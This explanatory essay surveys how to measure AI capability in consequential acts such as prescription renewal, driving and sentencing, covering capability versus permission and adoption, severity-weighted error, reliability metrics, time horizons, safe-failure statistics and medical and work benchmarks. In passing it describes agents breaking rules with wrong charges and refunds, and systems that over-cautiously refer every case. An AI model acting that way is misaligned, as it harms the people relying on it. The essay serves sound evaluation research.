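# Measuring what AI can do in acts with serious consequences, apart from whether it is permitted or used

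## What capability means when an act has serious consequences

Renewing a prescription is among the most routine acts in medicine. When a patient on a daily tablet runs low, a clinician checks that the patient still needs the drug, that the dose still fits, and that nothing new in the record (a pregnancy, a failing kidney, a second drug) has made it dangerous, and then authorises another supply. Most renewals cause no harm, but a wrong one can put someone in hospital. AI systems can now attempt the same checks. How often they do so outside a test depends on their skill, but also on medical law, what developers choose to sell, and whether clinics switch the software on.

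Researchers who measure AI capability in acts with serious consequences try to separate skill from permission and use. They want to know how well a system would renew prescriptions, drive a car, judge whether to detain a defendant or break into a computer network if someone gave it the task. How much people use AI for an act is often the easiest figure to find, but it can be low for reasons unrelated to skill, and it can jump when a regulator changes a rule.

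### What makes an act consequential

An act is consequential if its failure or misuse can cause serious harm to people, or if it is hard to reverse. Renewing a prescription qualifies even though nearly all renewals end well, because the few that don't can cause serious harm. Severity also varies a lot within one kind of act. Mistakenly renewing a hay fever tablet is a nuisance, while the wrong dose of a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed.

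Reversibility depends heavily on what a system's output connects to. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a governance framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, contrasts two AI agents (systems that act through software tools as well as producing text). One commits changes to a code repository, where a colleague can roll them back, while the other writes and runs control commands for an industrial chemical process, which nobody can undo. For a prescription renewal, reversibility depends on timing. A call to the pharmacy the same afternoon undoes an error, but a month later the patient has taken the tablets.

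Plenty of irreversible acts hurt no one, so a count of them is a poor count of consequential ones. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI developer examined just under a million actions that agents took through its models and put the irreversible share at 0.8%. Its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. (The company's own model, Claude, made these ratings, and the company could not see everything that its customers' systems did afterwards.)

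Who bears the harm also matters. A patient rarely chooses the software that checks the prescription, a defendant never chooses the risk score, and the owner of an attacked network has no say in the tools used against it. When a tool's mistakes harm its users, they tend to notice and stop using it, so how widely it is used reflects its quality to some degree. That feedback is much weaker when the mistakes harm somebody else.

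None of this gives a clear rule for deciding whether a particular act has serious consequences. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a developer can tell an agent to seek approval before consequential actions, but the agent may struggle to recognise which actions those are. A prescription renewal request with the same wording may be trivial for one patient and dangerous for another.

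### Capability as a conditional

Capability is how well a system would perform an act if someone set it to do so under stated conditions. This conditional form has a precedent in philosophy. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a definition, which it credits to Harding and Sharadin among others, that a machine learning system has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried".

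"Tried" is in scare quotes because this account doesn't require crediting the software with intentions. An output counts as an attempt at an act when aiming at that act explains the output better than any rival explanation does, and a tester can check this by altering the input. Suppose a model approves a renewal of metformin, a diabetes drug that is unsafe for people with severe kidney disease. The decision should change if the tester changes the kidney result from normal to very poor, but not if the tester only rewords the request. A model that approves every version is not assessing renewals, even though it would score 95% on a caseload where 95 requests in 100 deserve approval.

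The same reasoning applies to failures. A model trained to decline medical requests will score zero on renewals, but that score doesn't measure how well it would handle them if it tried. If the developer instead adds a filter that blocks prescriptions from reaching the user, the model and filter together cannot renew anything, but the model itself keeps its ability. A tester therefore has to say whether the score describes the model alone or the model with its filter. Refusal training and filters are both safeguards, and many disputes about what a model "can" do are really about whether to test with safeguards on. One difficulty for this account is that the meaning of "would succeed if it tried" becomes unclear if training has suppressed attempts so thoroughly that no prompt can bring one out.

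The claim "AI can renew prescriptions" is therefore incomplete until a tester specifies the conditions. The tester has to say whether the system is a model alone or a model with access to the patient's record and a database of drug interactions. The tester also has to set how much time and computing the system gets, how many attempts it has, and whether a person may correct it along the way. The test must specify whether it covers all renewals or only those for stable patients, and how success is judged, which might be by agreement with a clinician, an expert panel's verdict, or what later happened to the patient. Changing any of these conditions may change the score. A single failure under one prompt is weak evidence of inability, because the system might have succeeded with better instructions. Success under ideal conditions is strong evidence of what the system can do in those conditions,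 but much weaker evidence of what it can do in a clinic with messy records.

The choice of cases deserves some arithmetic. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe capability as a hidden property of a system that predicts success across tasks, and of which more is always better. The usual formula comes from the theory of educational testing:

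P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the case, and a sets how sharply success falls off as cases get harder. When a is 1, a system succeeds 98% of the time on a case four units below its own level, 67% of the time on a case 0.7 units below, and half the time on a case exactly at its level. So a headline figure such as "80% of renewals" depends on both the system and its caseload, and it drops when the same system is given sicker patients.

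Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also separate capability from propensity, a system's tendency to behave in a certain way. Too much or too little of a propensity can do damage. They illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. An over-cautious system takes the first option and a reckless one takes the third, though both may be able to calculate these values correctly. A renewal system could likewise fail by referring every patient to a doctor, or none, even if its knowledge of pharmacology is sound. In the paper's experiments, propensity and capability together predicted success better than either did alone. The researchers wrote deliberately easy multiple-choice questions so that tendencies would show, and how well the result carries over to clinical work is unknown. If an instruction to be more careful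 fixes the problem, a fair test of capability should include that instruction.

### From capability to use

Whether a capable system performs an act in the world also depends on permission, availability and adoption. Permission is whether law, professional rules and the developer's own restrictions allow the system to perform the act. Availability is whether the developer has released the system and the people who would use it can obtain it. Adoption is whether people who have access use it for the act.

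Take a hypothetical health service with 1,000 renewals to process.

| Stage | Renewals remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All renewals | 1,000 | |
| AI could do them to standard | 800 | 80% |
| The law also allows AI to do them | 400 | 50% |
| A system is on offer for them | 200 | 50% |
| Clinicians use it | 50 | 25% |

Capability is 80%, while use is 5%, the product of the four shares (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25). Reading the 5% as a measure of skill would underestimate it by a factor of sixteen. The shares in the lower rows can also change while the software stays the same. A regulator can raise the third row's share alone, as Utah has done for a limited set of cases in its prescription pilots. Low adoption may be some evidence about capability, if clinicians have noticed faults that the tests missed, but it can equally reflect habit or a login screen that is awkward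 to use.

Each share in the right-hand column describes only the cases that passed the previous stage. The shares are not independent, because lawmakers and users tend to admit the easier cases first. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 renewals are for stable patients on familiar drugs, and the system gets all of them right. The other 600 are harder, and it gets 400 of those right, or 67%. The law allows AI to handle only the easy group. Records from live use will then show no errors, though the system's capability is 80% across the whole caseload and 67% across the excluded cases. An analyst who assumed independence would instead underestimate the number of correct permitted renewals, multiplying 80% by the 40% of cases that the law admits and predicting 320 when there are 400.

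The same dependence makes simple forecasts of what a change in the law would do unreliable. Use would double from 50 to 100 if the law permitted all 800 renewals that the system can do and the later shares stayed the same, but those shares would probably change. A developer might decline to offer the system for patients with failing kidneys. Clinicians might trust it less for those patients, or they might want it more because those renewals take up so much of their time.

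The table also omits the 200 renewals that the system could not do to standard. A real statute, drafted around categories of drug and patient, could permit some of them. Use can therefore exceed capability as well as fall short of it, and exceeding it is more worrying when an act has serious consequences.

### Potential and deployment

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that proposed a scale of "Levels of AGI", makes a well-known case for measuring the second row of that table directly. It uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Under one of its six principles for defining AGI, "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", showing that a system can perform the required tasks at the required level should be enough, whether or not anyone has put it to work.

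"Levels of AGI" defines AGI by what a system can do, without requiring deployment, mainly because that requirement would add hurdles that are not technical, such as law, social acceptance, ethics and safety. The paper applies this reasoning to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by whether systems outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, so it might be able to do valuable work for years without producing any of that value. The same flaw affects a definition based on how many workers AI has replaced, rather than how many it could replace. Measuring capability apart from deployment also lets testers study dangerous skills, such as deception or advanced biochemistry, in a sealed environment before they cause harm.

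Another of their principles, that tests should resemble real tasks, conflicts somewhat with this one. Morris and colleagues concede that a system may do worse with ordinary users than on a benchmark. Their example is DALL-E 2, an image generator that they rate "Expert" for the quality of its pictures but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most people found it too hard to write good prompts. So a claim about "potential" still has to specify who is using the system. A renewal system might manage 800 cases when an engineer gives it tidy summaries and 600 when it reads the clinic's own notes. Both figures measure capability under stated conditions, and neither depends on whether anyone has adopted the system.

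The paper establishes what to measure but not how, because it offers no benchmark of its own. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later paper from Google, describes the levels as a first step but finds that people still often underestimate or overhype current tools for lack of empirical grounding.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that a system's independence, which people often treat as a sign of its skill, can vary separately from that skill. A developer can keep the model, its tools and its surroundings the same and still choose how far it acts without its user. The paper names five levels of independence after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A model with the same knowledge of pharmacology could help renew a prescription at any of these levels. As an operator, a clinician handles the renewal herself and asks the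 system to check for drug interactions. As an approver, she signs what the system has prepared. As an observer, she has a log of what it issued and an emergency off-switch.

Morris and colleagues hold a milder version of this view, in which rising capability "unlocks" higher autonomy but does not determine it. Feng and colleagues see an even looser link, since a fairly weak agent can run unattended on a simple, well-bounded job.

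Zheng and colleagues rate each ExxonMobil AI system on two five-point scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows. One system answers engineers' questions about oil field operations. They rate its capability at level three but limit it to level two, advice only, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is in the well. The ratings are based on descriptions of what the systems do, not task scores, so they illustrate the difference between capability and permission better than they measure it.

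Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent let it run without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Experience with the agent seems to lead people to use this setting more, though part of the rise may come from users eventually changing the default, which asks for approval every time.

Autonomy therefore needs its own measurement, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of it still rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first works alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen target, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more active help until the agent reaches the target. The tester records the least user involvement needed. For renewals, this might show that a system succeeds 80% of the time alone and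 95% of the time when a clinician briefly checks its work at the end.

That last step matters for misuse too. Feng and colleagues imagine two agents, one that earns money unaided and one that stalls until a user clicks "approve". A safety test that counts only unaided success would rate the second as less dangerous, but the risks are much the same if a user can supply the click, as someone who wants to attack a network would.

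### Acts that exist only through legal authority

A car can drive itself without a licence, and a break-in can happen even though it is forbidden. Some other acts are possible only because the law gives a particular person the power to perform them. A program can print "eighteen months", and that may be an apt term, but no one is sentenced to prison unless a judge says it in court. Similarly, a prescription renewal is only a suggestion unless it has a prescriber's authority behind it.

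If capability depends on legal authority, an AI system's capability to sentence is zero wherever the law reserves sentencing for judges, and a legislature could raise it overnight without any change to the software. Such a measure is really a measure of permission. Zheng and colleagues observe that organisations already make this distinction among their staff, where an employee may be fully able to do a task alone and still need approval first.

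A tester can measure the judgement and work behind the act. For a prescription renewal, that means reading the record, catching any drug interaction, and deciding whether to approve, adjust or refer. For a criminal sentence, it means summarising the case, working out the guideline range, perhaps estimating the chance of reoffending, and proposing a term. The tester can score each piece against a reference standard while an authorised person performs the act.

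In prescribing, those pieces cover nearly everything the patient cares about. Sentencing is harder, because part of its purpose may be to have an accountable person hear the defendant and then decide, and no measure of agreement with judges captures that. A claim that AI "sentences as well as a judge" can mean at most that its proposed terms match those judges gave in a particular set of cases, including the cases the judges got wrong.

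## Which numbers to use: success rates, rare failures and severity

Testers usually report accuracy, the share of cases that the system gets right. Accuracy gives every error the same weight. That hardly matters for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but ranking two prescription systems by accuracy can put the more dangerous one first.

Suppose system A gets 5% of renewals wrong, and its errors are needless referrals of hay fever patients to a doctor, each costing 1 on some scale of harm. System B gets only 1% wrong, but its errors are bad doses of blood thinner, each costing 100. Expected loss is the probability of each kind of failure times its cost, summed over the kinds:

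expected loss = Σ (probability of failure × cost of failure)

For A this is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 per renewal, and for B it is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. B is more accurate than A (99% against 95%) but does twenty times as much damage.

Someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error, and people will disagree about how many wasted appointments are as bad as one bleed. Using accuracy also involves that choice, because it gives every error the same weight. A tester who doesn't want to pick a ratio can report errors by severity and let readers apply their own. Here, anyone who thinks a dosing error is more than five times as bad as a needless referral will rate A higher.

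A harder problem is that the worst failures may not occur in the test. In their review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, the reliability engineers Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) measure risk in much the same way, as the probability of a violation times its average severity. They add that severity is often heavy-tailed in AI agents, meaning that most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. Suppose a system fails on 1% of cases, and 99 in 100 failures cause a loss of 1 while the other causes a loss of 10,000. Its expected loss is about 1 per case. A test of 1,000 cases will produce about ten failures, and there is a 90% chance that none is catastrophic. The tester would then estimate a loss of about 0.01 per case, a hundred times too low.

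### Many acts in a row

A busy clinic might process a hundred renewals in a day. If the system succeeds at 99% of renewals and failures are independent, the chance of getting through all hundred without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per renewal, the chance rises to about 90%. To have a 99% chance of no failures that day, the system has to succeed about 99.99% of the time.

Failures often aren't independent. A renewal system that misreads one laboratory's kidney results will misread all of them, so its errors come in clusters. The average is still one failure per hundred, but more than 37% of the clinic's days will have no failures, and some days will have many.

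Clustering matters more when one system checks another. If each system independently misses 1% of dangerous renewals, both will miss the same one about once in 10,000. If they run on the same model and tend to miss the same cases, the joint miss rate could stay near one in 100. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on one model tended to fail together, and they advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components fail independently.

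### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

A system with 60% accuracy might succeed on the same 60 patients every time, or it might have a 60% chance with each patient. The first is much easier to manage, because a clinic can find out which patients it fails on and send them elsewhere. Accuracy from a single run cannot separate the two. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to build twelve metrics that can, in four groups. These are the main formulas:

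| Dimension | Formula (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Consistency of outcome | average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | accuracy under disturbance ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Safety | 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations |

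If an agent approves the same refund request on three runs out of five, p is 0.6 and its consistency on that task is (0.2)² = 0.04. Five approvals or five refusals would each score 1. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent. This is deliberate, because the metric is meant to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Other consistency metrics check whether the agent takes similar steps each time, in a similar order and at a similar cost. To test robustness, the tester breaks the agent's tools, changes the format of its data or rewords the request. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% when users phrase requests differently scores 0.75.

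Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because averaging could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%. They weight a low-severity violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a high one at 1.0, so the worst failure counts only four times as much as the mildest. That range is too narrow for many consequential acts. Suppose every error by systems A and B counts as a violation. A, with low-severity errors 5% of the time, scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.9875. B, with high-severity errors 1% of the time, scores 1 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.99, which is higher even though B is the more dangerous system. Using the formula for prescriptions or driving would require a much wider scale.

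The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku) and mid-2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7), on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Agents attempted every task five times, then were also tested with five rewordings of each instruction and with tool faults injected at a 20% rate.

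Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of rising accuracy, reliability improved only slightly overall, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They usually chose similar kinds of action each time but varied the order. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the instruction was merely reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke rules much less often, and their violations were mostly mild, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind.

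It is hard to say how far this carries over to medicine or driving, because the study used only two benchmarks, ran each agent on a single software framework, and relied on a language model to judge rule violations. The researchers also turned off the deliberate randomness in models' outputs where they could, so the models may be less consistent in ordinary use than they were in these tests.

For consequential acts, reliability seems worth measuring separately from accuracy, even as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability will follow from better models. They accept that a system that never errs is also perfectly consistent, but reply that no current agent is close to 100% accuracy on realistic tasks. Even at 99%, it matters a great deal whether the errors affect the same recognisable group of patients every time.

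### Time horizons and the success bar

A quite different kind of summary gives the length of the work that a system can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the Berkeley nonprofit METR, introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks against the clock. It runs the model several times on the same tasks and fits a curve:

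P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from educational testing, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty.

Solving for t at a success rate of 80% instead of 50% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a flatter curve, with a β below 1, makes it shorter still. In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizon was a little over an hour, about a tenth as long, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

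Even an 80% success rate is far too low for prescribing. One of the method's main authors wrote in a January note on its limitations, published by METR (2026), that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Extending the Opus 4.6 curve to 99% would give a horizon of roughly twenty seconds, but that figure is unreliable. According to the note, a real estimate at 99% would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

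The curve is also a poor guide near the top because one slope has to fit both easy and hard tasks. When METR erased all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Other reasonable curves cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks matters even more. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66.

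The models have since outgrown those tasks. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The update also included work that requires judgement, on which models did worse. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed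 evaluations useful.

A long horizon in software doesn't imply a long one elsewhere. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to self-driving and computer use, and the January note puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Task length is also a bad proxy for stakes. A clinician may take only two minutes to renew a blood thinner, but a mistake could seriously harm the patient. A twelve-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can work through twelve hours of renewals without a mistake, because METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The metric suits breaking into a network, where each step depends on the last, much better than short acts done in large numbers. For those, the figure to look for is the failure rate per act.

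### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system renews 300 prescriptions in a pilot and harms nobody. Its observed failure rate is zero, but its true rate could be well above that. If the true rate is p and the renewals are independent, the chance of no failures in n of them is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

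(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate when n independent trials produce no failures. The 300 clean renewals rule out only rates of serious harm above 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the pilot needs 30,000 clean renewals. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

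Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

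That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. More common events require far less driving. The failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Testers can therefore learn about crashes fairly quickly, but they have to assume some link between crashes and deaths to infer anything about deaths.

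The 275 million figure depends on several assumptions. Each mile has to be an independent trial with the same risk, though the risk on an icy city street differs from that on a dry motorway. The test miles need the same mix of roads and weather as the human miles. The software must also stay the same, since a major update could change the rate being measured. Finally, the human rate has to be known and fixed, and Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that it is neither. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and one study they cite suggests that official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes.

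Events in real driving records are not always independent. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 on which test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode. Waymo's events varied about twice as much from month to month as independent events would. Under a model that assumed independence, Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling slightly, but once the analysis allowed for the extra variation, the trend was indistinguishable from zero.

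*Driving to Safety* also drew a technical objection from *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), which faulted RAND and others for using the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, an inaccurate approximation when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact calculation above. Kalra and Paddock used the bell curve only for the figures in billions of miles, where they would expect dozens of deaths and the approximation is reasonable.

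Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release and would also need simulation, focused tests and supervised pilots. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) argues that releasing imperfect cars earlier improves them faster and could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. That argument is about what to permit while safety is uncertain, and it doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

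### Deciding what counts as an error

It is usually clear whether a crash killed someone, but two doctors may well disagree about whether to renew a prescription. So a tester needs a reference standard to score each renewal decision against.

The easiest measure to collect is agreement with the professional who handled the case. Suppose clinicians and a system each make the right yes-or-no decision 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases, so the system looks worse than it is. A perfect system would score 95%, while one that made all the same mistakes as the clinicians would score 100%. Agreement can therefore show that a system behaves like a professional, but not that it is better than one.

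A panel of experts who review each case removes many individual mistakes. Panels cost more, and their members may have learned the same habits in training and so make the same errors. They also usually judge from the written record, without seeing the patient.

Real outcomes, such as whether a patient bled, are closest to what people care about. But they take time to appear, and luck affects them, so a patient can bleed after a sound decision or come to no harm after a reckless one. Many outcomes also can't be observed. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have offended while free. And some parts of an act, such as whether a sentence was just, have no later event to check them against.

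Whichever standard the tester picks, its error rate limits what the test can detect. An answer key that is wrong in 5% of cases can't establish that a system fails in 1%. In the airline benchmark, for example, earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, accuracy rose significantly across the models. Calibration improved too, because a faulty key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

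### Comparing with people who do the same act

A system's 2% error rate means little without knowing how often people err on the same cases. The system and the clinicians should get the same patients, records and time, and the people scoring the decisions shouldn't know which were the system's. Comparing the system's results on stable patients with clinicians' results on all patients would make the system look better than it is.

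The comparison should also include severity. Suppose that on 1,000 renewals the system makes 20 errors, four of them serious, and clinicians make 30, one of them serious. If a minor error counts as 1 and a serious error as 100, the system's total is 416 and the clinicians' is 129.

The result can depend on which people the AI is compared with. Kalra and Paddock used the death rate for all vehicles, including motorcycles, whose rate is about twenty times the average. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the human rate, so self-driving cars would have to be safer to match it. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, the American insurers' road safety institute, warns that the public crash databases don't make it easy to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. METR times contractors who are new to each task. Staff who already know the code would often be faster, and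 using their times would shorten the horizons.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the author's workplace, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and judged them by the standard Epoch expects of an employee. None met it, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general capability, so a model can rank first among models and still do a job less well than an employee is expected to.

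### Confidence and handing over a case

A system that can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong can pass those cases to a person. This requires both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches results, so about 95% of the renewals it rates as 95% certain are right. Discrimination means that its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. A system that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence is useless for deciding which patients to refer.

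The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination. The always-80% system has an average squared error of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. A system with the same success rate that reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong does better, with an error of 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.02. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse, a discouraging result for referral.

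Pan and colleagues would count a system as successful when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person. Many benchmarks would mark the same response as a failure, which favours systems that guess. But giving full credit for every referral goes too far, because a system that referred every case would get a perfect score without resolving any.

Giving referrals a penalty solves this. If the penalty is L for a wrong renewal and r for a referral, and the system's confidence is c, acting is better when (1 − c) × L is less than r. With blood thinners, where L might be 100 and r might be 1, the system should act only above 99% confidence. With hay fever tablets, where a mistake is no worse than a referral, it should act whatever its confidence. The rule depends on calibration. If the system is right only 90% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, the expected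 penalty for renewing a blood thinner is 10, ten times the penalty for referring.

The value of r has to include the clinician's own mistakes. For example, a system working alone might make 50 errors in 1,000 renewals. When allowed to refer cases, it might decide 700 with 7 errors and refer the other 300 to clinicians. If clinicians get 5% of these harder cases wrong, that adds 15 errors, for a total of 22. Reporting only the system's 1% error rate would leave out the 300 referrals and 15 of the 22 errors.

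### What a report should state

A report on a consequential act needs enough figures for readers to work out the expected loss themselves and compare it with what people achieve. For prescription renewals, an invented but adequate set of results might look like this:

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| System and conditions | Named model version with access to patient records, safeguards on, no human correction |
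| Cases | 3,000 consecutive requests at four clinics |
| Reference standard | Three-pharmacist panel, unaware of who decided; members disagreed on 2% of cases |
| Decided and referred | 2,400 decided, 600 referred |
| Errors in decided cases | 24 (1.0%) |
| Serious errors in decided cases | 0; 95% upper bound 1 in 800 |
| Clinicians on the same 2,400 cases | 36 errors (1.5%), 1 of them serious |
| Clinicians on the 600 referred cases | 30 errors (5%), 2 of them serious |
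| Repeated runs | Same decision on all five runs in 97% of cases |
| Reworded requests | Accuracy on decided cases falls from 99% to 97% |
| Calibration | Decisions rated 99% certain were right 98% of the time |

With these results, the system and clinicians together make 54 errors, compared with 66 if clinicians handle everything. There is much less evidence on serious errors. A difference between zero and one serious error in 2,400 cases could easily be due to chance, and if a serious error is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the few serious errors could do more harm than all the others combined.

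## Tests on constructed tasks

A tester could produce most of those figures without involving patients. She would write a fictional request to renew a blood thinner prescription, attach an invented record showing a failing kidney, and see whether the system approves the supply or refers the case. Nobody takes the tablets, so the law that reserves prescribing for clinicians doesn't apply. No clinic has to adopt the system, and the developer can lend the tester a model months before releasing it. Testing with constructed tasks therefore doesn't depend on permission, adoption or release.

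Constructed tasks are less realistic than real requests because the tester decides what goes into the record and usually includes everything the right answer depends on. Real requests arrive with laboratory results missing, and nobody points out which line of the record matters. Test designs differ a lot in how much of this difficulty they reproduce.

### Medical question sets

In OpenAI's HealthBench, one of the simpler tests, a model reads a conversation about someone's health and writes the next reply. OpenAI developed the 5,000 conversations with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field. Physicians also wrote the scoring criteria, of which there are about 48,000. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria a reply meets. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports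 that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

A checklist suits medical advice better than a single right answer does, but an average score can hide a serious failure. If ten criteria carry equal weight, a reply that meets nine scores 90%, even if the tenth was telling the patient to go to hospital immediately. The survey found that frontier models had doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year. Worst-case performance was still a third lower, and models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context, which matters more for prescribing than the rise in average scores.

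OpenAI also reported that its models GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians who wrote their own replies. The criteria cover five areas, including completeness, so a doctor who writes three sensible sentences probably loses points for leaving out details that a patient wouldn't miss.

A successor, *HealthBench Professional*, uses conversations that physicians wrote with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for medical staff. The conversations cover advice on a patient's care, paperwork and medical research, and at least three physicians settle the scoring criteria for each one. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 beats physicians on this test even when the physicians have unlimited time and web access. OpenAI chose the examples partly because its current models did poorly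 on them, so those models probably score lower than they would on ordinary clinical questions, and the test may be easier for a rival's model with different weaknesses. The test scores text that a clinician would read before making a decision, not acts such as issuing a prescription.

### Blind comparison of finished work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked models for finished work instead of advice. The OpenAI researchers recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who created 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations from their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

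The main results cover 220 of these tasks, each attempted three times by every model. Three other professionals from the same occupation judged each attempt, ranking the deliverables without labels showing who had made them. Each comparison took over an hour. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, up from 12.5% for the older GPT-4o. All of these models are now well behind the frontier.

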